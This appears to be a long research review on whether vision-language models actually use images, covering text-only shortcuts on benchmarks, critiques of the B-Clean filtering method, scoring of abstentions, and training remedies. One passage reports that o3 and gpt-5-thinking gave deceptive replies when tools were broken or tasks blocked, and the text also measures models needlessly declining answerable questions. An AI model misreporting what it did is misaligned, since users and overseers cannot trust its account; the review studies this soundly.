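The best evidence that a model can score highly without using the images comes from a model that can't take images as input. Asadi and colleagues trained a small, text-only version of Qwen2.5, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from the public part of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with all the X-rays removed. On questions held back from training, it beat the frontier models and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Qwen's developers had released the original model about nine months before ReXVQA appeared, so its earlier training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

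The way ReXVQA was made helps explain this. GPT-4o wrote its four-option questions from radiologists' written reports, without using the X-rays (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The same process produced the training and test questions, so a pattern in one set will probably appear in the other. More than a third of the questions test whether a model can tell which findings are absent. Radiologists rule out some findings far more often than others, and a model could learn those frequencies from text alone.

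The comparison with radiologists is less impressive than it sounds. The human readers in Pal and colleagues' study were three residents, doctors still training as radiologists, who scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3% on questions about 200 cases. They presumably hadn't practised on 100,000 questions of the same kind. The text-only model's result shows that a model can do well on ReXVQA by learning its patterns, but it is no evidence that the model could help a patient.

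Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish such patterns from general knowledge. They split each benchmark's questions into parts, trained a text-only model on all but one part, and tested it on the remaining part, repeating this until they had tested every question. On VSI-Bench, which asks about distances, sizes and counts in videos of rooms, this training raised the score by 17.9 points. One pattern was that more than half of the counting answers were "2". On MMMU, a benchmark of college subjects, the training made almost no difference, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images, probably from general knowledge.

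Training can also teach a model patterns that raise its score without improving its vision. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. A reader who saw only the first figure could conclude that the model had become much better at judging space.

### Telling a model to guess

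People who build benchmarks often look for questions that don't need the image by asking a model to guess without it. This may miss some of these questions. GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when Asadi and colleagues added a sentence to the usual instructions that said the image had been removed and asked for the model's "best guess" and its reason.

The drop appeared on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, the model did better under the usual instructions in 23 of the 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. If the instructions made no difference, a split that uneven would be very unlikely.

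Asadi and colleagues think that a model told to guess becomes cautious and reasons only from what the question states, while a model led to expect an image answers as though it could see one and draws on patterns it wouldn't use deliberately. Another experiment gave some support for this. Naming the benchmark in the instructions raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both benchmarks they tried, possibly because the name helped the model draw on questions from the same source in its training data.

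The experiment doesn't rule out simpler explanations for the lower score. The extra sentence also asked for a reason, and it contradicted the other instructions, which still told the model to answer from the image. To separate these effects, the researchers would have to ask for a reason in both versions and vary only whether they mention the missing image.

### How B-Clean works

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for removing questions that models can answer from the text alone. They run each model they want to compare on the benchmark without images. They then remove every question that at least one model got right, and compare the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. An optional step, which they didn't use, also removes questions that a specially trained text-only model can answer.

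They applied B-Clean to three benchmarks with three models. The last column of the table shows the share of questions the method would remove if all three models guessed at random.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 right without images | Gemini 2.5 Pro right without images | Gemini 3 Pro right without images | Questions kept | Removed | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
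| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 829 | 858 | 772 | 428 | 75.3% | 57.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 877 | 984 | 758 | 514 | 74.3% | 48.8% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 456 | 468 | 335 | 240 | 77.0% | about 52% |

The next table shows accuracy with the images, in percent, before and after the removal.

| Model | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 61.5 → 15.4 |
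| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 → 68.2 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 63.5 → 22.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 → 72.8 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| Random guessing | 25 | 20 | about 22 |

Asadi and colleagues take the lower scores and the changes in ranking as signs that the original results partly reflected answers that models could give without the images. They also warn that the new scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

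### How much guessing removes

B-Clean treats one right answer as proof that a question doesn't need its image, but a model guessing at random will still get some questions right. With four options, three independent random guesses are all wrong 0.75³, or 42%, of the time, so B-Clean would remove 58% of the questions even if their text contained no clues. With five options, it would remove 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

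The version of MMMU-Pro that Asadi and colleagues used has four options per question, and MedXpertQA-MM has five. They say MicroVQA also has five, but Burgess and colleagues report that random guessing scores 22% on it, so some of its questions must have fewer. At that chance rate, the expected removal is about 52%.

The actual removals were 17 to 26 points higher than these figures, so the text did help the models. But many of the questions were probably removed because of lucky guesses. Suppose all three models could work out the same 30% of MMMU-Pro from the text and guessed the rest independently. Each would score 47.5% without images, close to their actual 45–50%, and B-Clean would remove 70% of the questions, more than half of them because of lucky guesses.

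Real models don't guess independently, because they learn from similar text and tend to favour the same answers. Their lucky guesses therefore overlap more and remove fewer questions, but the problem remains and gets worse as models are added. Ten models guessing independently would remove 94% of a four-option benchmark. Ahmed and colleagues found that at least one of five models was right without the image on 46.1% of the questions in their ten collections. That is a much smaller share than B-Clean removed, even though B-Clean used two fewer models. The difference is probably due in part to some of Ahmed and colleagues' questions being open-ended, which makes them harder to guess.

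Repeating the test with the answer options in a different order each time would help identify models that were picking letters at random. It wouldn't catch a model that always gives the most common answer and happens to be right. Burgess and colleagues use the example of a question about the color of grass in a photograph. A model can guess that the grass is green without seeing it. B-Clean would remove this question, although it still tests whether the model looks, because the grass could be brown.

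### Questions on which the usual answer is wrong

B-Clean also raises the share of questions whose likely answer is wrong. Burgess and colleagues describe a microscope image in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistook stress granules for ribosomes, which are very common in the scientific literature. Suppose a benchmark has ten questions that seem to point to ribosomes, and "ribosomes" is the right answer to seven of them. If three models all answer "ribosomes" without seeing the images, B-Clean removes those seven questions and leaves the three where "ribosomes" is wrong.

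If a model then gives the same answers with the images, its score drops from 70% to zero, while random guessing would get a fifth to a quarter of the remaining questions right. A model can therefore score below chance after the cleaning, and GPT-5.1 seems to have done so on MicroVQA. It got about 37 of the 240 remaining questions right, where random guessing would get about 52. This is fairly good evidence that it often gave the same answer with the image as without it.

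B-Clean selected questions that GPT-5.1 had first answered wrong, so the 15.4% doesn't show that the model sees almost nothing in microscope images. The selection also keeps questions that are hard for other reasons, and questions whose official answer is mistaken, since a model rarely matches a mistaken answer with or without the image. If 3% of MicroVQA's official answers were mistaken, those questions could make up 13% of the cleaned set.

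B-Clean discards a lot of evidence of image use. In the published results, Gemini 3 Pro got about 717 MicroVQA questions right with the images. Only about 56 of these were in the cleaned set, so B-Clean had removed about 661. Gemini had got 335 of the removed questions right without images, so there were at least 326 that it failed without the images and got right with them. B-Clean removed these because another model had got them right without the images. Some of Gemini's failures may have been refusals, in which case the image may only have stopped it from refusing, but a test of image use should keep the rest.

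The changes in ranking are also small. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after the cleaning. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two of them, but their scores on the cleaned sets differed by only about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM.

MicroVQA has a milder form of the same selection problem. Burgess and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find and rewrite questions that were easy to answer without the images. Every model scored lower after the rewriting, but GPT-4o lost 41% of its earlier accuracy, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, which weren't used in the rewriting, lost about 35%. A developer could therefore make a rival's model look worse by using it to find and rewrite a benchmark's questions.

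Brown and colleagues use a better control. They compare the effect of their removals with the effect of removing the same number of questions at random. A hand-designed cleaning of VSI-Bench widened the gap between their trained video model's scores with and without the videos from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while random removal left it at 12.4 on average. On MMMU, removing 100 questions widened another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range that random removals produced. B-Clean would need a slightly different comparison, because its rule guarantees that every model scores zero without images on the questions it keeps. The researchers would need to clean the benchmark using one set of answers given without images, then measure the gap with a fresh set.

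### What the benchmark scores still show

Asadi and colleagues' main claim doesn't depend on B-Clean. A high score on many visual benchmarks doesn't show that a model used the images, and the text-only radiology model proves this for ReXVQA. The ablation results support the same conclusion for other benchmarks, though less strongly after correcting for chance. On MMMU-Pro, the newer models got nearly half of the questions right without images, even though the benchmark's designers had already removed questions that text-only models answered correctly.

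The results don't show that the models ignore images, and Asadi and colleagues say they aren't claiming that. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, the three models scored between 67% and 73% with the images, although all three had failed every one of those questions without them. Luck on a second attempt could explain only a small part of those scores. A mirage score of 75% doesn't mean that the image contributed only a quarter of the right answers. A doctor might reach a diagnosis from the patient's history and then confirm it on the scan, and removing the scan wouldn't change the answer.

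Published responses have mostly accepted the finding and paid little attention to B-Clean. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, calls the paper "damning" and, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, cites the chest X-ray result as a sign that "something is deeply wrong". Ben-Levi and colleagues come closer to testing the method. They trained probes to detect replies that didn't depend on the image, and the probes became substantially less accurate when B-Clean's rule was used to label the replies that did. This would make sense if the rule confuses luck with image use, but their own labels were also approximate, so the result is only weak evidence against B-Clean.

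### Needing an image and knowing when it is inadequate

Ablation tests whether a model needs the image to get the answer right. It can't show whether the model notices when an image doesn't contain enough information, because every question in these benchmarks is supposed to be answerable from its image. A model's accuracy could fall to chance without the images, which would pass the ablation test, and the model might still state the width of an ottoman that is hidden behind an armchair in the photograph.

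To find out, researchers have to keep the image but reduce what it shows. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) does this with MedGemma, the medical model that scored highest in Pal and colleagues' tests on ReXVQA. The researchers took images that MedGemma had interpreted correctly and added more and more noise or blur. They then examined its behavior at the level of damage they identified as the breaking point for each collection.

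On 346 photographs of skin lesions, MedGemma still answered every question at that point, and about 64% of its answers were wrong with noise and 65% with blur. It had answered correctly when the images were clear, so it did depend on them, but it didn't decline to answer once they had become too poor to use. It did better on 256 photographs of retinas, declining 84% of the time when the images were blurred but only 35% of the time when they were noisy.

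## How should a test score answers, abstentions and requests for more evidence?

A test of whether a model recognises when an image is inadequate needs some questions that can be answered from the image and some that can't. Otherwise, a model could get full marks by refusing every question. The tester also has to decide in advance how to score replies such as "probably 214, but I can't see the last digit".

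### Building matched pairs

A matched pair is two test items that differ only in whether the image is enough to answer the question. For the question "What is the number on this door?", the tester photographs the door, then hangs a coat over the number and takes the photograph again from the same position. A model that gives a number both times must have guessed when the number was covered, and one that declines both times is over-abstaining. The question and the corridor are the same both times, so neither can explain a difference between the two replies.

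When Tripathi re-photographed his scenes, he kept the camera and lighting fixed unless he was testing their effect. The simulator that Pramono and colleagues used can produce hundreds of pairs and records how every scene ends.

A test may record an outcome that viewers can't see, so people have to check the items. One of Pramono and colleagues' complete videos came with a question about which colour landed face up on a die. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to answer on the grounds that a second die had covered the first. The researchers count this as a mistake, but if Gemini described the video accurately, it was right to decline and the label was wrong. Models averaged only 25.5% on these dice questions, and guessing among six colours would give 16.7%, so it would help to know how well people can see the dice.

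At least two people should look at each image independently, at the size the model receives and without knowing the intended label. Items they disagree on belong in a separate group, since no reply to them is clearly wrong. He and Chen used VizWiz photographs as unanswerable training examples only if at least seven of ten annotators had voted the question unanswerable.

Checking a sample afterwards takes less work but leaves errors in the test. In He and Chen's test, about 7% of the labels may be wrong, so a lead of two or three points between good models means little. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that checked their unanswerable questions, was also one of the eleven they tested. It came first at judging whether questions were answerable, perhaps partly because it had already identified every unanswerable question in the set as unanswerable.

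### Clues that give the label away

A correctly labelled item can still contain a clue to its label. He and Chen looked for such clues in earlier tests by giving an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only the image or only the question from each item. They then trained a small classifier on the model's hidden states to predict whether the full item was answerable, which should not be possible from the image or the question alone.

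A classifier that saw only the image could tell whether a table question in *TUBench* was answerable 99.67% of the time. *TUBench* made questions unanswerable by blanking out cells, so the classifier only had to detect a blank. Real tables often have blank cells that don't affect the answer, and a model trained on these items might refuse to answer questions about such tables. *MM-UPD*, a collection of multiple-choice questions, removed the correct option in one part, and a classifier could predict the label there from the text alone 99.84% of the time.

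A question-only classifier's fairly high accuracy doesn't always mean that the questions leak which items are answerable. On UNK-VQA's pictures with masked objects, the classifier was right 61.46% of the time, but it could have scored this by calling every item unanswerable, because 61.46% of them are. Its accuracies on answerable and unanswerable items average 49%, about what chance would give.

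Matched pairs can also contain cues that reveal which version is unanswerable. If the tester hangs a coat in every unanswerable photograph, a model can learn to decline whenever it sees a coat. Pramono and colleagues found that classifiers trained and tested on the same type of video perfectly separated answerable from unanswerable videos, from the model's first layer onward, because the two versions look different. This does little harm if the model has never seen the labels, but it would spoil a test of a model trained on similar pairs.

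Asking the same two questions about two photographs can prevent a model from using the photograph or the question alone to predict whether an answer is available. Suppose a coat hides the door number but not the name plate in the first photograph, and the name plate but not the number in the second. If the tester asks for both facts from each photograph, each photograph has one answerable and one unanswerable question, and each question is answerable from only one photograph. Tripathi combines photographs and wordings in a similar way to balance yes and no answers. But his main score leaves out one of the four combinations, and in the remaining three the answer for the changed photograph is always "yes".

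Answerable and unanswerable items should also come from the same source. Saadat and colleagues wrote their unanswerable questions about surreal and fictional pictures but took their answerable ones from VQA v2, a collection of ordinary photographs, so a model could do well on both by declining to answer whenever a picture looked strange.

He and Chen removed questions whose wording gave away the label, which made their test fairer but narrower. Of the unanswerable questions that remain, 52% concern something too small or unclear and 44% something hidden, with some overlap, while fewer than 2% need knowledge from outside the picture. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle questions such as whether milk smells sour.

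### What a "cannot tell" option changes

Users seldom remind a model that it may decline, so the main test should send the image and question as a user would and let the model reply in its own words. Offering a "cannot tell" option hints that some questions have no answer. It also lets a model get credit by luck, since one picking at random among five options would choose it 20% of the time. A test with such a hint, like He and Chen's explicit yes-or-no judgment, measures what a model can do when reminded. That result is useful to developers who can put the reminder into their app.

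Telling models that they may answer "I don't know" can change which one looks best. In Pramono and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash led under the ordinary prompt, but Gemini 3.1 Pro overtook it when the prompt allowed that answer. The ordinary prompt wasn't neutral either, because it included a statement that the model's output guided a robot in real time and a request for a final answer.

The reply format can also affect how often a model abstains. When the researchers required separate fields for the reason and the answer, LLaVA-Video-7B's abstention on unanswerable items fell from 35% to 15%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 49% to 54%. A tester should therefore use the same instructions and reply format as the product people will use, and run the version with a reminder separately.

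### Classing a reply

The tester should write the rules for scoring free-text replies before seeing any results. Pramono and colleagues classify a reply by whether it commits to an answer. They count "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" as an answer, which is sensible because a person or robot relying on it would go left.

They also count a reply of "neither" to a two-choice question as an abstention, which is a riskier rule. In one scene, the question is whether a ball ended up in the left bin, the right bin or somewhere else. The researchers describe the reply that the ball "will not enter either bin" as a correct hesitation, although it predicts that the ball will end up somewhere else.

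Three language models applied the rules by majority vote, reading only the text of each reply. All three agreed on 88% to 99.5% of the items, depending on the task. This shows that the rules are easy to apply consistently, but not that they are good rules. People should also check a sample of the replies, especially the hedged ones. In a separate analysis of unsupported answers, human annotators identified 13 replies in which a model admitted that it couldn't know the answer and then gave one. An automatic classifier missed eight of them.

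Sorting replies into answers and abstentions also hides differences that matter to the user. The table shows one reasonable way to classify the replies if the coat covered only the last digit of the door number.

| Reply | Class | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| "214" | Unsupported answer | None, even if the number happens to be 214 |
| "Probably 214, but I can't see the last digit" | Unsupported answer with a hedge | None, but record the hedge |
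| "It starts with 21. The coat hides the rest" | Weaker answer that the image supports | Full |
| "I can't tell" | Abstention without a reason | Partial |
| "I can't tell because the photo is too dark" | Abstention with the wrong reason | Partial, and record the error |
| "The coat hides the last digit. Can you move it?" | Abstention with a useful request | Full |

He and Chen use both a basic judge and a stricter one, which gives no credit for a refusal unless the reply names the missing evidence. The two scores can differ widely. One method they tested began every refusal with the same apology and left the model to complete the sentence. With this method, the model chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 81% of the questions, but only 26% of its replies gave the right answer or the right reason for abstaining. In one refusal, the model wrote that a photograph contained no blue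 billboard, when the billboard was there but too far away to read.

### Two models on one test

Suppose two models take a test with 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable items.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable items: right | 80 | 70 |
| Answerable items: wrong | 20 | 10 |
| Answerable items: abstained | 0 | 20 |
| Unanswerable items: answered | 100 | 40 |
| Unanswerable items: abstained | 0 | 60 |

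Ordinary accuracy counts right answers to answerable questions, and by that measure Model A leads Model B by 80% to 70%. If abstaining on an unanswerable question also counts as correct, Model B leads by 65% (130 of 200) to 40% (80 of 200).

Model B abstained on 60 of the 100 unanswerable items, so its abstention recall is 60%. It abstained on 80 items in total, so its abstention precision is 60/80, or 75%. Its false-abstention rate, the share of answerable items on which it abstained, is 20%. Model A never abstains, so its recall is zero and its precision is undefined.

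Precision depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. If Model B behaved the same way in an app where 900 of every 1,000 questions were answerable, it would abstain correctly 60 times and needlessly 180 times, and its precision would fall to 25%. Recall and the false-abstention rate would stay the same, so they are better for comparing results across tests with different shares of unanswerable questions.

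Pramono and colleagues combine accuracy with these two rates in the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score, or PECS:

PECS = accuracy on answerable items × max(0, abstention recall − false-abstention rate)

Model B scores 0.70 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.28. Model A scores 0.80 × 0 = 0. A model that always abstains has a recall and a false-abstention rate of 100%, so it also scores zero, as does one that abstains at random. On one set of flawed questions, Qwen3-VL-8B would have scored 0.33 without the subtraction, but its PECS was 0.21 because it declined 29% of the answerable items.

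The table shows some of their results. They calculated PECS for each of four sets of items and averaged the scores, so multiplying the columns gives slightly different figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall | False-abstention rate | PECS | PECS with "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 49% | 1.5% | 0.292 | 0.467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 30% | 1.5% | 0.199 | 0.564 |
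| Gemma 4 E4B | 47% | 43% | 2.8% | 0.160 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 72% | 18% | 0.7% | 0.126 | 0.447 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.018 | 0.224 |

Gemma had a higher PECS score than GPT-5 Pro under the ordinary prompt, despite being much less accurate, because it declined more of the unanswerable items. Which model is better depends on how much harm an unsupported answer does, and PECS has no setting for that. PECS also gives zero to any model that answers every item, even if it gets all the answerable ones right.

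A simpler alternative is to count a pair only when the model handles both of its items correctly. A model that always answers or always abstains still scores zero. Given the totals above, Model B could score anywhere from 30 to 60 of the 100 pairs, so the tester has to keep the reply to every item.

### Making a guess cost something

Under ordinary grading, a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores zero, so a model has nothing to lose by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep guessing partly because developers try to raise scores on tests graded this way. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the instructions and basing the penalty for wrong answers on that threshold.

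Let t be the threshold and p the probability that the model's answer is right. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). The expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, doesn't change the sign:

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

So answering raises the expected score only when p exceeds t. A wrong answer loses three points at t = 0.75 and nine at t = 0.9.

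On an unanswerable item, any definite answer counts as wrong. At t = 0.75, Model A scores 80 − 3 × 120 = −280 and Model B scores 70 − 3 × 50 = −80. Model B does better, but a model that refused every question would score zero and beat both. That ranking is fair if half of the images really are inadequate and a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good. In the app where 900 of 1,000 questions are answerable, Model A would score −120 and Model B +240, so the mix of items in the test should match the intended use.

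The tester can set t by weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the benefit of a right one, much as the referral threshold is set by weighing a missed cancer against a needless visit. A single value of t may not be enough, because calling a live socket dead is far worse than calling a dead one live, and the two errors should carry different penalties.

A small reward for abstaining may not discourage guessing. Tripathi gives 0.25 for an abstention, nothing for a wrong answer and the model's stated confidence for a right one, so overstating confidence never lowers the score. His questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that guessed at random and always claimed 100% confidence would average 0.5, twice what it would get for abstaining. It would also beat the model in his worked example, which averages 0.367 by giving one right answer with 85% confidence, abstaining once and answering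 wrongly once.

A model can adjust its answers to a particular threshold only if the prompt states it, but stating it also signals that the model may abstain. The tester can therefore run the test twice with the same penalties, once without mentioning the threshold or abstention, to measure the model's usual behaviour, and once with the threshold stated, to measure whether the model can adjust.

### Risk at different levels of coverage

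A developer who hasn't chosen a threshold can use a risk-coverage curve to compare many. Coverage is the share of items the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Model A has 100% coverage and 60% risk, while Model B has 60% coverage and about 42% risk.

Those are single points. To draw a curve, the tester ranks a model's answers by stated confidence, then drops the least confident ones in steps and recalculates the risk each time. If 54 of Model B's 60 most confident answers are right, the developer could show only those 60, for 30% coverage and 10% risk. If the risk stays at 42% however many answers the developer drops, the model's confidence is useless for deciding which answers to show.

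Two equally accurate models can have very different curves, as Tripathi found with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He sums up each curve in a number that is zero when confidence is uninformative and below 1 even when the ranking is perfect. The limit by his formula is about 0.89 for a model that gets 80% of its answers right and 0.69 for one that gets half right, so using this number to compare models with different accuracy is a little unfair to the less accurate one.

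### Scoring a request for another view

A test should separately score three kinds of failure when a model requests more evidence. The model may not have needed the evidence, the evidence may not settle the question, or the model may get the right evidence and then fail to use it.

Matched pairs show whether a request for more evidence was needed. Asking for another photograph is a mistake if the first already shows the door number, but correct if a coat covers it. Zhang and colleagues' two-stage task with misleading rooms had no items that could be answered from the first photograph, so needless requests carried no penalty.

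To score requests for more evidence, the tester prepares several further views and has people mark which of them settle the question. If a coat hides the object, a photograph with the coat lifted would settle it, but a sharper photograph of the coat would not. Tripathi requires a single reason for each limitation and ranks obstruction first, so a photograph that is both dark and blocked is labeled only as obstructed. In contrast, He and Chen allow several reasons, which is better for scoring requests because the user may need to both add light and move the coat.

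The tester then supplies the view that the model asked for. To check whether the model uses it, the tester can supply a version showing the number 214 in one run and a version showing 241 in another. The model's answer should change with the number. In some runs, the tester should instead supply a view that doesn't help, and the model should still decline to answer or ask for something else.

A small deduction for each request discourages a model from requesting more evidence every time. Suppose t is 0.75 and each request loses 0.1 points. A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of −0.6 if it answers at once. If another view would make it 95% sure, its expected score would rise to 0.8, or 0.7 after the deduction, so it should request the view. A model that is already 98% sure has an expected score of 0.92 if it answers at once and can't score more than 0.9 if it makes a request. The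 deduction should reflect the inconvenience of getting the evidence, which is small for another phone photograph and large for a trip to a clinic.

### A protocol for reading medicine labels

Suppose a developer wants to test an app that reads doses from users' photographs of medicine labels.

1. Decide with pharmacists how much worse a wrong dose is than no dose, and derive t from that. Set the pass mark before testing.
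2. Collect photographs from the kind of people who will use the app. Make crossed pairs in which a thumb, a fold, glare or the edge of the frame hides either the dose or some other fact. Add photographs of the wrong packet and requests with no image.
3. Have two pharmacists independently record what each photograph settles. Keep the items on which they disagree out of the main score.
4. Train one classifier on the images alone and another on the questions alone. If either predicts the labels much better than chance, with answerable and unanswerable items weighted equally, revise the items.
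5. Run the app with its real instructions and output format, several times per item. Run it again with a reminder that it may decline.
6. Class the replies by written rules. Have a person read every reply that gives a dose the photograph doesn't show, every hedged reply and a sample of the rest.
7. Offer further photographs when the app asks for them, and score whether each request was needed, would settle the dose and changed the answer.
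8. Report accuracy, abstention recall and the false-abstention rate for each kind of gap, and the penalty score for the mix of photographs that users are likely to send. An average can hide a total failure. In Pramono and colleagues' test, models abstained 41% of the time when two balls raced through a tunnel, but never when the question was whether a block would slide off.
9. Use enough unanswerable items. If the app invents no dose in 300 independent trials, the true rate is probably below 1%, by the usual 95% standard. That could still mean almost ten invented doses for every 1,000 unreadable labels, so an app with many users needs a larger test.

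## What makes models more careful, and at what cost?

If an app invents doses in testing, its developer can change the model's instructions, retrain the model, alter its internal computations or give it more evidence. Any of these may make the model decline to answer more often. The change is worthwhile only if the extra abstentions are mainly on questions the image can't answer.

### Telling the model it may decline

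An instruction is the easiest remedy to apply because it needs neither training nor access to a model's internals. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, found that it works very well on ordinary photographs. Six models had to sort 3,000 photographs into ten categories, such as cat and automobile, and could reject any that didn't fit. In the preprint, *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025), GPT-4o-mini rejected 97% of the photographs that fitted no category. Its precision implies that it wrongly rejected about 2% of those that did fit.

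The same kind of instruction did much worse on electrocardiograms. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 500 drawings of random lines, but its precision of 36% implies that it also rejected about 890 of 1,000 real recordings. Wang and Nalisnick count the rejections of real recordings as errors. But the instruction also applied to recordings that the model couldn't classify as normal or abnormal, so these rejections may have been correct responses from a model that can't read electrocardiograms.

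The models sorted 5,000 telescope images of galaxies by shape, and they were less accurate on the galaxies that human volunteers disagreed about. Telling them they could reject images improved their accuracy only marginally. Wang and Nalisnick suspect that the models know too little about galaxies to notice when a shape is ambiguous. To check this, they had each model describe the same image 20 times and measured how much the descriptions varied. The descriptions varied more as the researchers added noise to ordinary photographs, but no more for disputed galaxies than for clear ones. A developer could use this method, which needs no labelled answers, to predict whether such an instruction will work.

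Instructions to be careful lose more right answers when an object is hidden. Zhang and colleagues had models first state whether the visible evidence was sufficient and whether the viewpoint could mislead, and choose "Cannot determine" if either check failed. On hidden objects, GPT-5-mini's rate of correct abstention rose from 8.4% to 30.4%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 66.2% to 54.7%. Because the test had many more answerable questions, GPT-5-mini gained about 290 correct abstentions but lost about 530 right answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained about 40 correct abstentions and lost about 300 right answers.

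### Rewarding an honest admission

During training, OpenAI rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it couldn't complete a task, whether the cause was a missing image or something else. Some tasks were programming problems with an obstacle, such as no network access. In others, OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors.

Besides improving greatly on missing charts, gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive replies less often than o3 on programming tasks (17% against 47%) and when browsing tools were broken (11% against 61%). It improved much less on *AbstentionBench*, where it abstained on 53% of the unanswerable questions and o3 abstained on 44%. The benchmark's text questions include many kinds of gap that OpenAI doesn't describe simulating in training.

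This comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two models differ in other ways. The *AbstentionBench* figure measures only recall, so it doesn't show whether gpt-5-thinking also declined more answerable questions. The gain doesn't necessarily last either, as GPT-5.2's poor results with missing charts show.

### Training on blank and wrong images

Ahmed and colleagues propose a two-stage method, TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence), which trains models on the blank and wrong images that ordinary training leaves out.

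The first stage trains only the module that connects the visual encoder to the language model. For each question, it compares the correct image with four incorrect ones. If s₀ is the similarity between the question and the correct image, and s₁ to s₄ are the similarities for the others, the loss is:

loss = −log [exp(s₀/0.2) / (exp(s₀/0.2) + … + exp(s₄/0.2))]

The loss is log 5, or 1.61, when all five similarities are equal, and falls to 0.43 when the correct image scores 0.5 and the others score 0.1. Training therefore favours a module that can identify which image belongs to the question.

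The second stage, called support completion, trains a small set of added weights in the language model. It presents each of 3,000 questions with the correct image, an all-black image, a wrong image from the same field (such as another chest X-ray) and an image from a different field. It trains the model to answer normally when shown the correct image and to refuse when shown any of the other three.

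Ahmed and colleagues applied this recipe to ten models in 15 training runs. The models produced mirages on 45–88% of the blank and wrong images in a held-out test before training, and on 3–18% afterwards. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs.

| Image supplied | What the rate counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| All black | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, different field | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
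| Wrong, same field | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | False abstentions | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The method eliminates almost all mirages on blank images but only about a third of those on wrong images from the same field. A hospital that sent the model the wrong patient's X-ray would still get many unsupported answers.

The rate of false abstentions also varies unpredictably between training runs. InternVL3-8B declined 6% of the correct images after one run and 44% after another that differed only in its random seed. A developer can reduce false abstentions after training by lowering the model's score for the word that begins a refusal. In one Qwen run, this cut them from 29% to 10% but raised mirages from 6% to 10%.

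The second stage seems to account for nearly all of the improvement. With the first stage alone, Qwen's mirage rate rose from 45% to 73%. With the second alone, it fell to 6% on the questions used for development, about as low as in the best runs with both.

The gain carries over well to new subjects. When Ahmed and colleagues trained on nine of the ten subject collections and tested on the tenth, the mirage rate averaged 9.0%, compared with 8.5% after training on all ten. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, the full method cut mirages from 38% to 5% with almost no change in accuracy.

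The training carries over less well to new kinds of invalid image. A model trained on both kinds of wrong image but no blank ones still produced mirages on 22% of blank images. Training on unanswerable questions about correct images hardly helped, and the mirage rate was still 77%. The model seems to learn to check whether the image is the one the question is about, which is a different skill from noticing that the right image hides the answer, as when a coat covers a door number.

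### Training on hidden and misleading views

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about furnished rooms and tested it on rooms it hadn't seen. For hidden objects, accuracy rose from 53% to 75% on answerable questions and from 69% to 95% on unanswerable ones. This is better than the instruction, which raised accuracy on one kind of question but lowered it on the other.

On misleading views, the share of answers based on apparent size fell from 59% to zero, but abstentions rose from 38% to 86%, and answers giving the true size relation rose only from 3% to 14%. Accuracy on views from roughly equal distances rose from 16% to 79%, so the model wasn't refusing every size question. It had apparently learned which views to distrust, but not how to work out the sizes.

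The percentages for misleading views are all consistent with a sample of just 29, so they are rough. The test rooms came from the same simulator as the training rooms, so the results don't show whether the model would distrust a misleading photograph of a real room. They also don't show whether training on hidden objects alone would help with misleading views.

### Steering internal activations

*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's hidden state while the model processes the question, without changing its weights. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry in the list, called a feature, corresponds to a direction in the hidden state.

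To find features related to abstention, they took 5,000 questions about photographs and made four unanswerable versions of each. They swapped the photograph, asked about an absent object, added a false premise or removed the correct answer option. They kept the unanswerable items on which the model had chosen "Unanswerable" and the answerable ones it had got right. For each feature, they then calculated:

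difference = average activation when abstaining − average activation when answering correctly

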